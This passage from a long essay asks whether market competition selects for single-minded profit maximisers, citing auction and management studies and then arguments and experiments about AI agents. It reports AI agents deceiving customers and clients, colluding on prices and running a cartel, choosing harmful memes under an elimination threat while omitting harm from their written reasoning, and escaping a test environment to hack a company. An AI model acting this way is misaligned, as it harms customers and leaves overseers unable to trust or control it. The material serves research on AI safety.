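| City of Garland | 13% |
| Tenaska Frontier | 5% |

The other six companies earned between 6% and 41% of the available profit. Each company gave up an average of $1,000 to $4,000 an hour. They could have avoided most of this loss without sophisticated theory, because the grid operator published everyone's combined bids after two days. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that TXU would have earned 97% of the available profit if it had chosen the best response to its rivals' bids from three days earlier. The researchers found little sign that the companies learned over the first year and a half.

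These auctions handled only about 2% to 5% of the state's power, so some companies may have thought they weren't worth much attention. The less capable companies mostly asked too much for their power and sold too little of it. Their mistakes also cost everyone else money, because the grid operator had to run more expensive plants while these companies' cheaper plants stood idle.

The differences between factories are even more striking. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow reported gaps of more than five to one in China and India.

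Poor management explains part of this. In 2007 Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published management scores for 732 manufacturing firms in America, Britain, France and Germany. Better-managed firms were more productive and more likely to survive, and bad management was more common where competition was weak. Bloom and four colleagues later gave free management advice to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The researchers concluded that lack of information was the main reason the owners had not adopted these methods earlier.

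### When a slightly better optimiser wins

None of this protects a firm that reasons worse than its rivals. Alchian's point that only relative success counts applies to reasoning too, so a maximiser who finds half of the available profit will beat competitors who find a third. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao found evidence of this in America's local telephone markets. After those markets opened to competition, firms whose managers were better at anticipating their rivals were more likely to survive.

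Luck can outweigh a small advantage in reasoning for years. Suppose that better reasoning adds one percentage point to a firm's yearly growth, while luck varies every firm's yearly growth with a standard deviation of ten points. After ten years, the better reasoner has a 59% chance of being larger than a rival that started at the same size. If better reasoning adds five points instead, the chance rises to 87%.

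Suppose there are 100 firms of each type and each firm's luck is independent. The good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and even with a one-point advantage, the better reasoners have about a 99% chance of being larger as a group after ten years. The market can therefore select a type of firm quite reliably even when chance largely decides how each firm does. A one-point advantage would still take centuries to transform the industry through growth alone.

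This calculation fails if the better reasoners tend to succeed or fail together. A hundred investment funds that use the same model of risk can all be ruined on the same day. It also fails if there are only a few firms, as in aircraft manufacturing, where one bad decision can outweigh decades of slightly better judgement.

The same reasoning applies to scruples. Because competence varies so much, a well-run firm can afford to keep a river clean, which may be an important reason so many decent firms survive. But in an industry with hundreds of similar firms, the expense still puts the scrupulous ones at a disadvantage as a group, and the large differences in competence only make this harder to see. The exception is when scrupulous firms also tend to be more competent. If Frank is right that responsible firms attract better staff, the better work of those staff could cover the expense of keeping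 the river clean.

### Simple rules or large organisations?

In a complex environment, simple rules do better where information is scarce and results are noisy, as with the equal split, while calculation does better where the same problem comes up repeatedly and feedback is quick. The Texas auctions took place every hour, so a firm could have learned its rivals' behaviour within days.

Large organisations also gain more from calculation, because finding a better method costs about the same for a firm of any size. A pricing team that costs $300,000 a year and raises profit by 3% pays for itself only if the firm's annual profit is more than $10 million. In Texas, Hortaçsu and colleagues found that a company's size was the strongest predictor of how skilfully it bid, and that its managers' education mattered less. When a large, skilled company took over a small, unskilled one's bidding in their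 simulations, the market became more efficient despite having fewer competitors, because the small company's cheap plants ran more often. When a large company took over a medium-sized one, its extra power over prices outweighed this benefit.

However, size doesn't guarantee good decisions. TXU owned more generating capacity than any other company in Texas but earned only half as large a share of its available profit as Reliant did. The retailers that charge the same price everywhere are mostly large chains, while a shop with a single branch can set its prices to suit local customers. Better reasoning also brings diminishing returns. In the Texas simulations, raising the least skilled companies to the middle level made the market 9% to 16% more efficient, but improving the mid-level companies achieved less. Where most firms are already competent, a maximiser needs something other than better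 reasoning to gain a large advantage, and taking from customers or workers may be one of the few options left.

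## Would AI strengthen selection for single-minded maximisers?

Many of the limits on maximisers are human. A café owner can't try a million combinations of decisions, and the managers of a large company spend some of their time pursuing their own promotion. An AI system that ran a business might escape some of these limits, and several writers argue that competition would then select for single-minded maximisers quickly, which it has so far done slowly or not at all.

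### Bostrom's two futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which challenges the belief that evolution tends towards richer and more valuable forms of life. He imagines a time when human minds can run as software and copy themselves as fast as they can pay for computers. Minds that spend all their income on more copies soon outnumber those that spend some of it on music or friendship. Blume and Easley's patient owner took over the market in the same way, by spending less on himself.

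Bostrom suspects that humour, dancing and similar pleasures lasted because they were hard-to-fake signals of health and wit. If software minds could prove their abilities more efficiently, these pleasures would use resources without bringing any competitive benefit. In his second scenario, minds outsource their work piece by piece to specialised programs until nothing conscious is left, and the economy could keep growing with nobody to enjoy the results.

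He proposes worldwide coordination to change which kinds of mind succeed, because a single country that protected its music lovers would fall behind the rest. He presents these futures as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Hendrycks on natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument in 2023 about AI systems that develop gradually from today's. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These closely match the conditions for market selection.

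AI development plausibly meets all three conditions for selection. A bank and an army will adapt AI systems to different purposes, developers build new versions from old ones and imitate each other's successes, and customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

Hendrycks then explains why people might lose control of this process. Suppose a company checks everything its advertising AI produces. After a year without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and later stops giving the AI detailed instructions. A competitor that keeps checking falls behind. Eventually AIs design their own successors, and a new generation might take minutes instead of decades.

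The last step concerns which systems spread. Hendrycks compares an AI whose rule is never to break the law with one whose rule is not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects not to be caught, so he expects it to do better. He also expects selection to favour AIs that merely seem useful, are hard to switch off, or gather resources and influence. He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this.

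Animals sometimes evolve to help each other, but Hendrycks doubts that AIs would evolve to help people for the same reasons. Animals help their relatives, and people aren't related to AIs. Animals also return favours, but people may have little to offer a much more capable AI.

His use of "selfish" is much broader than "predatory". He says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard the supermarket that undercut the small grocer also behaved selfishly. Extra options aren't always an advantage. Frank's honest contractor got work that a known maximiser couldn't, and a company may likewise refuse to let an AI that might break the law control its bank account.

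As historical evidence, Hendrycks cites developers' move from programs whose rules people could read, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are hard to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the networks became more selfish.

### Which way does selection push?

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model, when biology and economics are full of them. He does appeal to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

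change in average = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z measures how much of the trait an agent has, w is the number of copies it leaves, W is the average number of copies, and d is the average difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent. The first term, a covariance, measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second, an average, measures change during copying.

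Suppose half of all AI sales agents obey the law strictly and half are lax, and lax agents leave 10% more copies than strict ones. Selection alone would raise the lax share to 52.4% in one generation. But if developers also find 5% of the lax agents in each new generation and retrain them to be strict, the lax share falls to 49.8% after one generation and eventually settles at 45%.

| Lax agents retrained in each generation | Lax share in the long run |
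|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 9.1% or more | None |

Lewontin's conditions ensure that some traits will spread, but they don't determine whether laxness is one of them or how hard developers will push back. If customers prefer strict agents, the first term is negative and lax agents decline even without retraining. But retraining works only on lax agents that developers can identify. Hendrycks fears AIs that behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

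*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines, and a few "mutants" multiply unusually fast. If nobody can perfectly distinguish mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome. The economy then consists of machines making machines, and people consume nothing.

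### Domesticated or feral?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people choose the traits. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that the more closely intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles the natural selection that made wild animals fierce. Even ruthless competition between AI companies needn't favour selfish systems if the people doing the choosing want obedient ones.

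Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that domestication depends on who controls reproduction. It considers house cats only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised, whereas breeders don't let aggressive dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

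The comparison with domestication should reassure a company more than its customers, because an AI that is safe for its owner can still be used to harm others. As Human Progress notes, people bred pit bulls to attack other animals but not their owners. A garage would similarly want a sales agent that obeys it, and if selling brake pads that customers don't need is profitable, an obedient agent might sell many of them.

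In a 2026 PNAS paper, *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argue that AI systems capable of true Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some programs evolved into parasites, and others later evolved to exploit those parasites.

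Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals gives false reassurance. A farmer who selects cows for better milk doesn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which is what lets people control other animals. There may also be no single breeder, because anyone can copy and modify an AI system whose developer has published its parameters, and some users will want it to evade filters or keep people hooked.

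Boudry responded with a comment in PNAS and a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he writes that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. He also argues that a variety of users may make it less likely that one selfish type of AI prevails, just as thousands of dog breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He likens cigarettes to AIs designed to hook people, because the harm comes from a company's pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution.

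The chess example is weak, because a chess program never handles money or deals with customers. The cigarette comparison may be a good reply to Hendrycks, but it also supports much of what critics of markets claim, because cigarettes did enormous harm while remaining entirely under their makers' control.

Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a method that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people choose the tests, which mostly involve fixing software bugs and solving coding problems.

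Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into vulnerable computers to make copies. They conceded that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argued that the ability could let evolution begin.

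Boudry would want to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness. He argues that developers currently retrain models that show signs of deception, so deception makes a system less likely to spread. Müller and colleagues think waiting for that kind of evidence would be reckless. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest narrowing this disagreement by having regulators assess how capable an AI deployment is of evolving, with measurable thresholds that would trigger controls.

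In a response to Boudry in *What Does AI Want?*, a reader reported a more recent incident in which a system running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and moved its control servers between public services over a weekend. If the report is right, it shows that AI systems can escape, which is the kind of evidence Müller and colleagues count. It doesn't meet Boudry's standard, because the system escaped once and that standard requires generations of competing copies.

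Boudry and the authors disagree less about policy. He rejects their general appeal to precaution, blaming precaution for needless deaths when countries burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

An AI system can be dangerous without being selfish. Boudry stresses that a language model has no stake in its own survival, but he also points out that viruses cause enormous harm without wanting anything. Market selection doesn't depend on selfishness either. Alchian's argument applies to any firm that happens to earn more, whatever the people or machines inside it want.

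### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how automated companies might ruin humanity even if each roughly followed its owners' instructions. In his story, companies automate their management, and the most automated ones negotiate faster and win more business. Companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web". Eventually the web needs nothing from people, and the companies' human directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run short.

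Critch blames competition more than any one machine. In his scenario, each automated chief executive at first meets its human board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them. The chief executive may warn the board that its decisions will suffer. All the boards would prefer to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may discourage them from trying.

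Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that companies loyal to their shareholders would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as possible, and would differ only in what they eventually did with the proceeds. He asked why such companies would secure electricity for their factories but not oxygen for their owners, and why a loyal chief executive wouldn't explain the problem to the board. He also argued that preserving human values reduces efficiency very little, even over cosmological time.

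The growth formula for market selection shows why the size of the cost matters. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size, and the first doubles every year by reinvesting everything. If the second spends 1% of its income on people, it grows by 99% a year, and the first needs over 900 years to reach 99% of the market. The share the second company has to spend also falls as it grows. After ten years it is nearly 1,000 times as large, so about 0.001% of its income would pay for what 1% paid for at the start.

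Supervision could slow growth far more. If waiting for the board's approval cut the second company's growth from 100% a year to 50%, its rival would have 99% of the market in about 16 years. Critch agrees with Christiano that supporting people would cost little in the long run. But he worries that in the early years, companies that ignore human values might move faster than those that stop to consult anyone.

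Christiano's argument therefore works best if AIs can act quickly and still be trusted to pursue their owners' aims. It also relies on a version of the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy that others use. He grants that competition could still cause harm through war or insecure property rights, for example if one bloc of countries saved much more than another and came to dominate it.

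Each man also indicated what would count against his view. Christiano wanted to see a specific decision in which a loyal automated company stops benefiting people. Critch said he would put more weight on making AI obedient if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

### Copies instead of colleagues

Two firms can often earn more by merging. Suppose a quarry is the only supplier of a cement works, which is the only seller of cement. The quarry spends $10 per tonne of cement, the works has no other costs, and the price of cement in dollars per tonne is 100 minus the number of tonnes sold each day. If the two firms set prices separately, each adds its own mark-up. The quarry charges $55 per tonne, the works charges $77.50, and together they earn about $1,519 a day. If they merge, they charge $55, sell twice as much cement and earn $2,025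 a day. Buyers also gain from the lower price.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2019 that, because of such gains, AI would greatly increase the size of firms. Companies stop growing partly because coordination becomes harder as they add people. A firm with 10 employees has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk or might disagree, while a firm with 1,000 has 499,500. Large companies also have to watch for staff who shirk, hide information or pursue their own careers. If all the workers were copies of one AI that was loyal to the chief executive, most of these difficulties would disappear. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

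Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that AIs can exchange information almost instantly, and that their designers can try to remove any incentive to shirk. They cite a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants operating across many industries. They caution that a large firm doesn't necessarily have power over prices, and that such power doesn't always harm consumers.

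Copies may also all make the same mistake, whereas some of the errors cancel out when a thousand managers misjudge a market in different ways. Loyalty is hard to guarantee too, because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, developers can't be sure what goals their training has produced.

Staffing a firm with copies of an AI could also remove a constraint on predation. Needless repairs can become unprofitable for a garage if its mechanics want extra pay for taking part, but software that writes repair estimates doesn't need to be paid. The software might refuse to recommend them because its developer trained it to, but if the developer has published the model's parameters, the garage may be able to retrain it to comply.

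If Dai is right about size, though, competition may weaken. A large firm with few rivals can survive whether it is kind or cruel, so its conduct depends more on who controls it. AI could make individual firms more single-minded while leaving fewer firms for the market to select among.

### Which limits remain?

AI has already loosened the limits on computation and attention. METR, which tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For a set of mostly software tasks, that length was about an hour in March 2025. METR found that it had been doubling about every seven months, and it has kept growing since.

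Some of the profit that firms overlook seems to require this kind of work. In the Texas electricity auctions, for example, an AI agent could have analysed the published bids for every hour of every day, which people would find tedious.

Cheap analysis also lets smaller firms optimise. The $300,000 pricing team in the earlier example was worth hiring only for a firm that earned more than $10 million. If an AI did the same work for $3,000, it would be worth buying for any firm that earned more than $100,000, including many garages and cafés. Some of these firms would use it to waste less food, while others would discover that they could add a hidden fee.

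AI could make it harder for firms to afford scruples. At present, a well-run firm can pay for a filter that keeps a river clean partly because many of its rivals are badly run. If AI made all of them competent, the cost of the filter would have a larger effect on which firms survived. If only some firms had good AI, the gaps between firms would widen, and the leaders would have more money to spend on keeping rivers clean or on undercutting their rivals' prices.

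Other limits have less to do with intelligence. METR's software tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, but businesses often get slow and noisy feedback. Measuring a fund's average return precisely takes centuries of records, which no amount of computing would replace unless the AI found better data.

Rivals also stay unpredictable if they have AI themselves. The players in Galla and Farmer's simulations often never settled on a strategy, and faster learning might just make such rivals change strategies more often.

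AI could make hidden quality a smaller or a larger problem. A driver might show an AI a photograph of her brake pads before paying for new ones, which would make it riskier for a garage to cheat her. But the garage's own AI might learn to recognise the drivers who never check.

Drivers may also have trouble judging their own AI. Hadfield and Koh warn that shopping agents could be biased towards certain marketplaces, or that a third party could manipulate them. If a million shoppers rely on agents with the same bias, their mistakes won't cancel out, and prices will stop reflecting what people want. AI agents might also be able to erase or falsify records of their past behaviour, which would make it harder for honest ones to profit from a good reputation.

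### Buyers shape the agents

Businesses and consumers will influence which AI agents developers build, and Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to one buyer can depend on what others have bought. Some agents may work best with others of the same type, so a popular type would become more useful as it spread and could take over the market. A developer might even sell rival firms agents that are good at working together to keep prices high. Other agents may do well because they exploit the most common type, or because consumers prefer them to it. These agents could do best while rare, which would keep the market mixed. Researchers have begun to test such interactions in simulated markets.

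People may also want agents that bargain harder than they would. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to its owner and $400,000 to a buyer, so a sale would create $100,000 of gains to share. Either could do well by sending an agent that refuses to accept less than $60,000 of this. If both do so, there is no sale, even though any price between $300,000 and $400,000 would have left both better off. People have always been able to send tough negotiators, but Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents' preferences are, in principle, much easier to choose. They warn of a race to the bottom that could destroy the gains from trade.

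This kind of commitment works only if the other side can see it, and AI might help with that too. In a 2004 paper that Hadfield and Koh discuss, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once. On Alexander's lake, each owner could install a program that runs the filter only if every other farm has installed the same program. If one owner changed hers, everyone would pollute and earn nothing, so she would do better to leave it alone and earn $700.

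The scheme needs all thousand owners to adopt it, and a lake where everyone pollutes is also stable. Modern AI systems make the scheme harder still, because their behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody can read like ordinary code. If developers solved that problem, other businesses could use the same method. The two cement works, for example, could install programs that held output at 22.5 tonnes each, raising the price their customers pay from $40 to $55 a tonne.

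## What happens when AI agents compete in experiments?

Researchers have begun to test these arguments by putting LLM agents into simulated markets. An LLM agent is a large language model set up to act over many steps, for example by trading or using tools. The agents have lied about products, fixed prices and posted abusive jokes, but for different reasons. Some experiments remove unprofitable agents and copy profitable ones, which is market selection. In others, a developer trains a model on whatever won customers before, or an agent responds to a threat. Only an experiment that removes and copies agents can directly test whether competition selects for maximisers. The rest mainly test whether predation is profitable and whether agents try it even when it isn't.

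### Selection among agents that don't know the rules

In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which each could give up money so that another received more. In each of ten generations, the half that earned the most survived, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, under the same rules, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while agents built on GPT-4o became less so. But these agents knew the rules and could plan with them in mind. The newcomers might also have changed the strategies in one direction regardless of which agents survived.

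Pilgrim and colleagues designed their own experiment to deal with both problems. Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

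In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In another, the agent paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) it wrote. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its instructions "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the instructions knew about the payments or the bankruptcies, and the agents had no memory and got no feedback.

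In the market with fines, an agent that is right with probability p earns an average of

100 − 500(1 − p)

units a round, so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. The agents began at 37%, which means that a typical one lost 215 units a round and would go bankrupt after about five rounds. In the market that charged for length, an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, and the agents began at about 309.

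The table shows averages over ten runs of each market. In the third market, no agent earned or paid anything, and the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents every round.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Each token costs 1 | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

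By the end, instructions in the market with fines included lines such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market that charged for length, one agent's instructions began "You are a silent calculator".

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though agents weren't charged for being accurate. Accuracy and answer length are correlated traits, so selecting for one also changes the other. A language model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working, and the correlation between accuracy and length across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. Removing the wordy agents therefore removed most of the accurate ones. Similarly, a call centre that kept only the staff with the shortest calls would lose many of the people who solve customers' problems.

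The selection term in the Price equation would include this fall in accuracy, even though only length affected an agent's income. But copying can also change a trait. For example, Claude might tend to write more careful instructions when asked for a variation, which would raise accuracy without any selection.

The market without payments is a control for that tendency. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, a rise of this size could be chance, but it suggests that copying explains part of the improvement in the market with fines, where accuracy rose 57 points and ended 27 points above the control. In the market that charged for length, copying probably raised accuracy while selection lowered it. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10% and ended 57 points below the control, so the effect of selection may have been about twice as large as the visible fall.

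This is good evidence that selection can change behaviour without anyone intending it, as Alchian argued. The agents that charged for useless answers behaved much like the selfish AIs that Hendrycks predicted, though none was pursuing anything for itself. But they could do this only because the market paid for wrong answers. When agents were fined for mistakes, the same process made them far more accurate. Correlated traits can also help decent firms, for example if responsible employers attract better staff, as Frank argues.

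The experiment provides less evidence about whether predators displace everyone else. In eight of the ten runs that charged for length, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. But no agent's income depended on what the others did, so the frequency dependence that keeps hawks from taking over could not arise. The average agent in the last round also still wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units, so the takeover was incomplete in that sense. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and tuned some of the settings in a trial run.

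### Training for sales, votes and attention

A developer who trains a model to win customers may cause similar side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose the one they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version.

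The table gives the results for the training method that also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. A second language model, GPT-4o, compared each message with the source material and flagged any that were false or misleading.

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
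| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 23% to 25% with Llama and from 27% to 30% with Qwen. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common with both models. All this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

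The size of the effect varies widely. Qwen's posts became almost three times as likely to contain false claims, and repeated checks gave nearly identical results. Llama produced three more deceptive sales pitches per thousand, which could easily be noise, since the untrained model's rate ranged from 1.8% to 2.5% between checks. The sales result looks starker in the abstract, which pairs a 6.3% gain from one training method with a 14% rise in deception from the other.

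El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the simulated shoppers were a good guide to what persuades people. This doesn't show that the false claims made the descriptions more persuasive. On social media, Llama won more contests while becoming more truthful, so deception wasn't necessary for success. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism rose again, but false claims in campaign statements didn't rise on average.

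Honesty seems to be a correlated trait here too. The training rewarded approval, and honesty changed along with it, usually for the worse. Nobody in the simulated audience could check a claim, return a product or remember who had misled them.

### Bidding for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned from a single contest. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of what it could really do, how long it would take and what it would cost. A simulated client chose between them based only on their public claims. Afterwards an agent reviewed the contest, including its opponent's moves, and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers tested six models on 50 contracts, and an auditor that could see the private descriptions counted the false claims.

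From the start, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of contests, even without permission to deceive. The table shows how three of them changed after rewriting their instructions, again without permission to deceive.

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Turns with a false claim, before | Turns with a false claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
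| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins, but much of the agents' improvement may have come from learning how to bid. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty also won far more often than before, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract.

The researchers' main argument against honesty is that it works less well in unfamiliar situations. They took strategies learned on one contract and tried them on nine new ones. Qwen won all nine after learning to deceive but only 67% after learning to be honest, a difference of about three contracts. The agents that had learned to be honest still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. By the auditor's count, Gemini and Kimi agents guided towards honesty made more false claims per contest than agents with no guidance.

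The paper also describes deception as evolutionarily stable. The experiment doesn't test whether a rare honest bidder could displace deceivers, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no population formed. The client never found out whether the winner could do the job. A real client would find out when the work was late, and might tell others.

### The threat of elimination

In Sakib, Haque and colleagues' *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose harmful options more often when their survival was at stake, even though those options earned them less. Each round, an agent read about a real event that had gone viral, then chose a meme about it and an online community to post it in. The agent earned "karma" points, which imitated Reddit upvotes. Some of the memes were harmful. For example, they contained slurs, mocked disabled people or presented made-up claims about a public figure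 as fact.

In the relaxed version, the agent had to grow its balance from 15,000 points to 25,000. In the version with pressure, it had to reach 50,000 and was told that its cautious play had produced a losing streak. It also faced elimination if its balance fell below 10,000. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%, while Mistral Small rose only from 31% to 38%.

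The researchers then varied each part of the threat separately, using three of the models and 33 events. A rule that eliminated agents which missed the target raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when it was stated calmly. Neither a higher target without that rule nor threatening language had a clear effect. Ordering the agents to maximise karma aggressively didn't increase harm either, which counts against the idea that single-mindedness is the source of the problem. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the elimination rule's effect runs from 1 to 17 percentage points.

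The reward rules explain why harm didn't pay. A typical funny meme earned about 4,500 points in the right community. A typical harmful one earned about 5,100 if it stayed up, but it had a 30% chance of removal, which cost the agent about 3,400. On average, a harmful meme therefore earned

0.7 × 5,100 − 0.3 × 3,400 = 2,550

points, or a little over half as much as a funny one. The agents knew the chance of removal, but not how much each meme would earn. They seem to have assumed that offensive jokes are popular enough to be worth the risk.

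A desperate agent can have good reason to gamble, as a losing football team does when it sends its defenders forward near the end. But here even a successful gamble earned only about 12% more than the safe choice. Pressure made the agents both more harmful and worse at earning karma.

The same rules largely decided the outcome of a separate tournament among all ten models. The top three agents chose harmful memes 22% to 23% of the time, and the bottom two about 90% of the time. Sakib and colleagues estimate that nine of the ten would have earned more by replacing their harmful memes with funny ones. This is evidence that good conduct wins when penalties are large enough, but it doesn't show that real platforms reward good conduct. The researchers calculate that harmful memes would begin to compete with funny ones if the chance of removal fell below about 9%.

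The size of the first result also depends on the design. When the researchers lowered the chance of removal to 20%, the effect of pressure grew by 7 to 17 points in the four models they tested. Raising it to 50% didn't reduce harmful choices. In the tournament, agents chose a harmful meme 63% of the time just after a removal, compared with 35% after a round without one. The researchers conclude that punishment doesn't deter agents, but part of the gap exists because the agents that chose the most harmful memes also had the most posts removed.

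Agents also became less open about what they were doing. When models judged 92 of the harmful memes outside the market, they called 81 of them harmful. Under pressure in the market, they mentioned harm or risk in their written reasoning for only 49 of the same 92. A supervisor who relied on that reasoning would have missed nearly half. Agents mentioned harm more often when advising a client than when playing for themselves, so the drop seems to depend on whose survival is at stake. But they also recommended harmful memes to clients more often than they had chosen them for themselves, so the threat to their own survival can't fully explain the harmful choices.

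This experiment involved no market selection, because it never replaced losing agents with copies of winning ones. If it had, the rules would have favoured agents that avoided harmful memes, and harm would probably have declined over time.

### Price fixing

Agents can also take from customers by cooperating with each other. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two agents each set the price of one product. Each could see its own sales and profit and its rival's prices, but the two could not communicate. After each set of markets, another language model studied both agents' records and rewrote their shared instructions to raise profits. The researcher forbade this model from using the instructions as a secret channel between the agents.

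Even before any rewriting, the agents charged more than competing firms would. After three rounds of rewriting, their prices were steadier, and each agent's profit was closer to what it would earn if one firm owned both products. Total profit didn't change significantly. The rewriting therefore made the collusion more reliable without clearly making it more expensive for customers. The agents behaved similarly in new markets.

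Both agents received the same instructions from a model that had seen both sides' records. The result supports Hadfield and Koh's concern that a developer might sell rival firms agents that work well together. It is weaker evidence about rivals whose agents come from different developers.

The firm Andon Labs tests agents from different developers in a much more detailed simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers by email, setting prices and answering complaints. In the "arena" version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. But Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports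 that it had been told to maximise profits at all costs.

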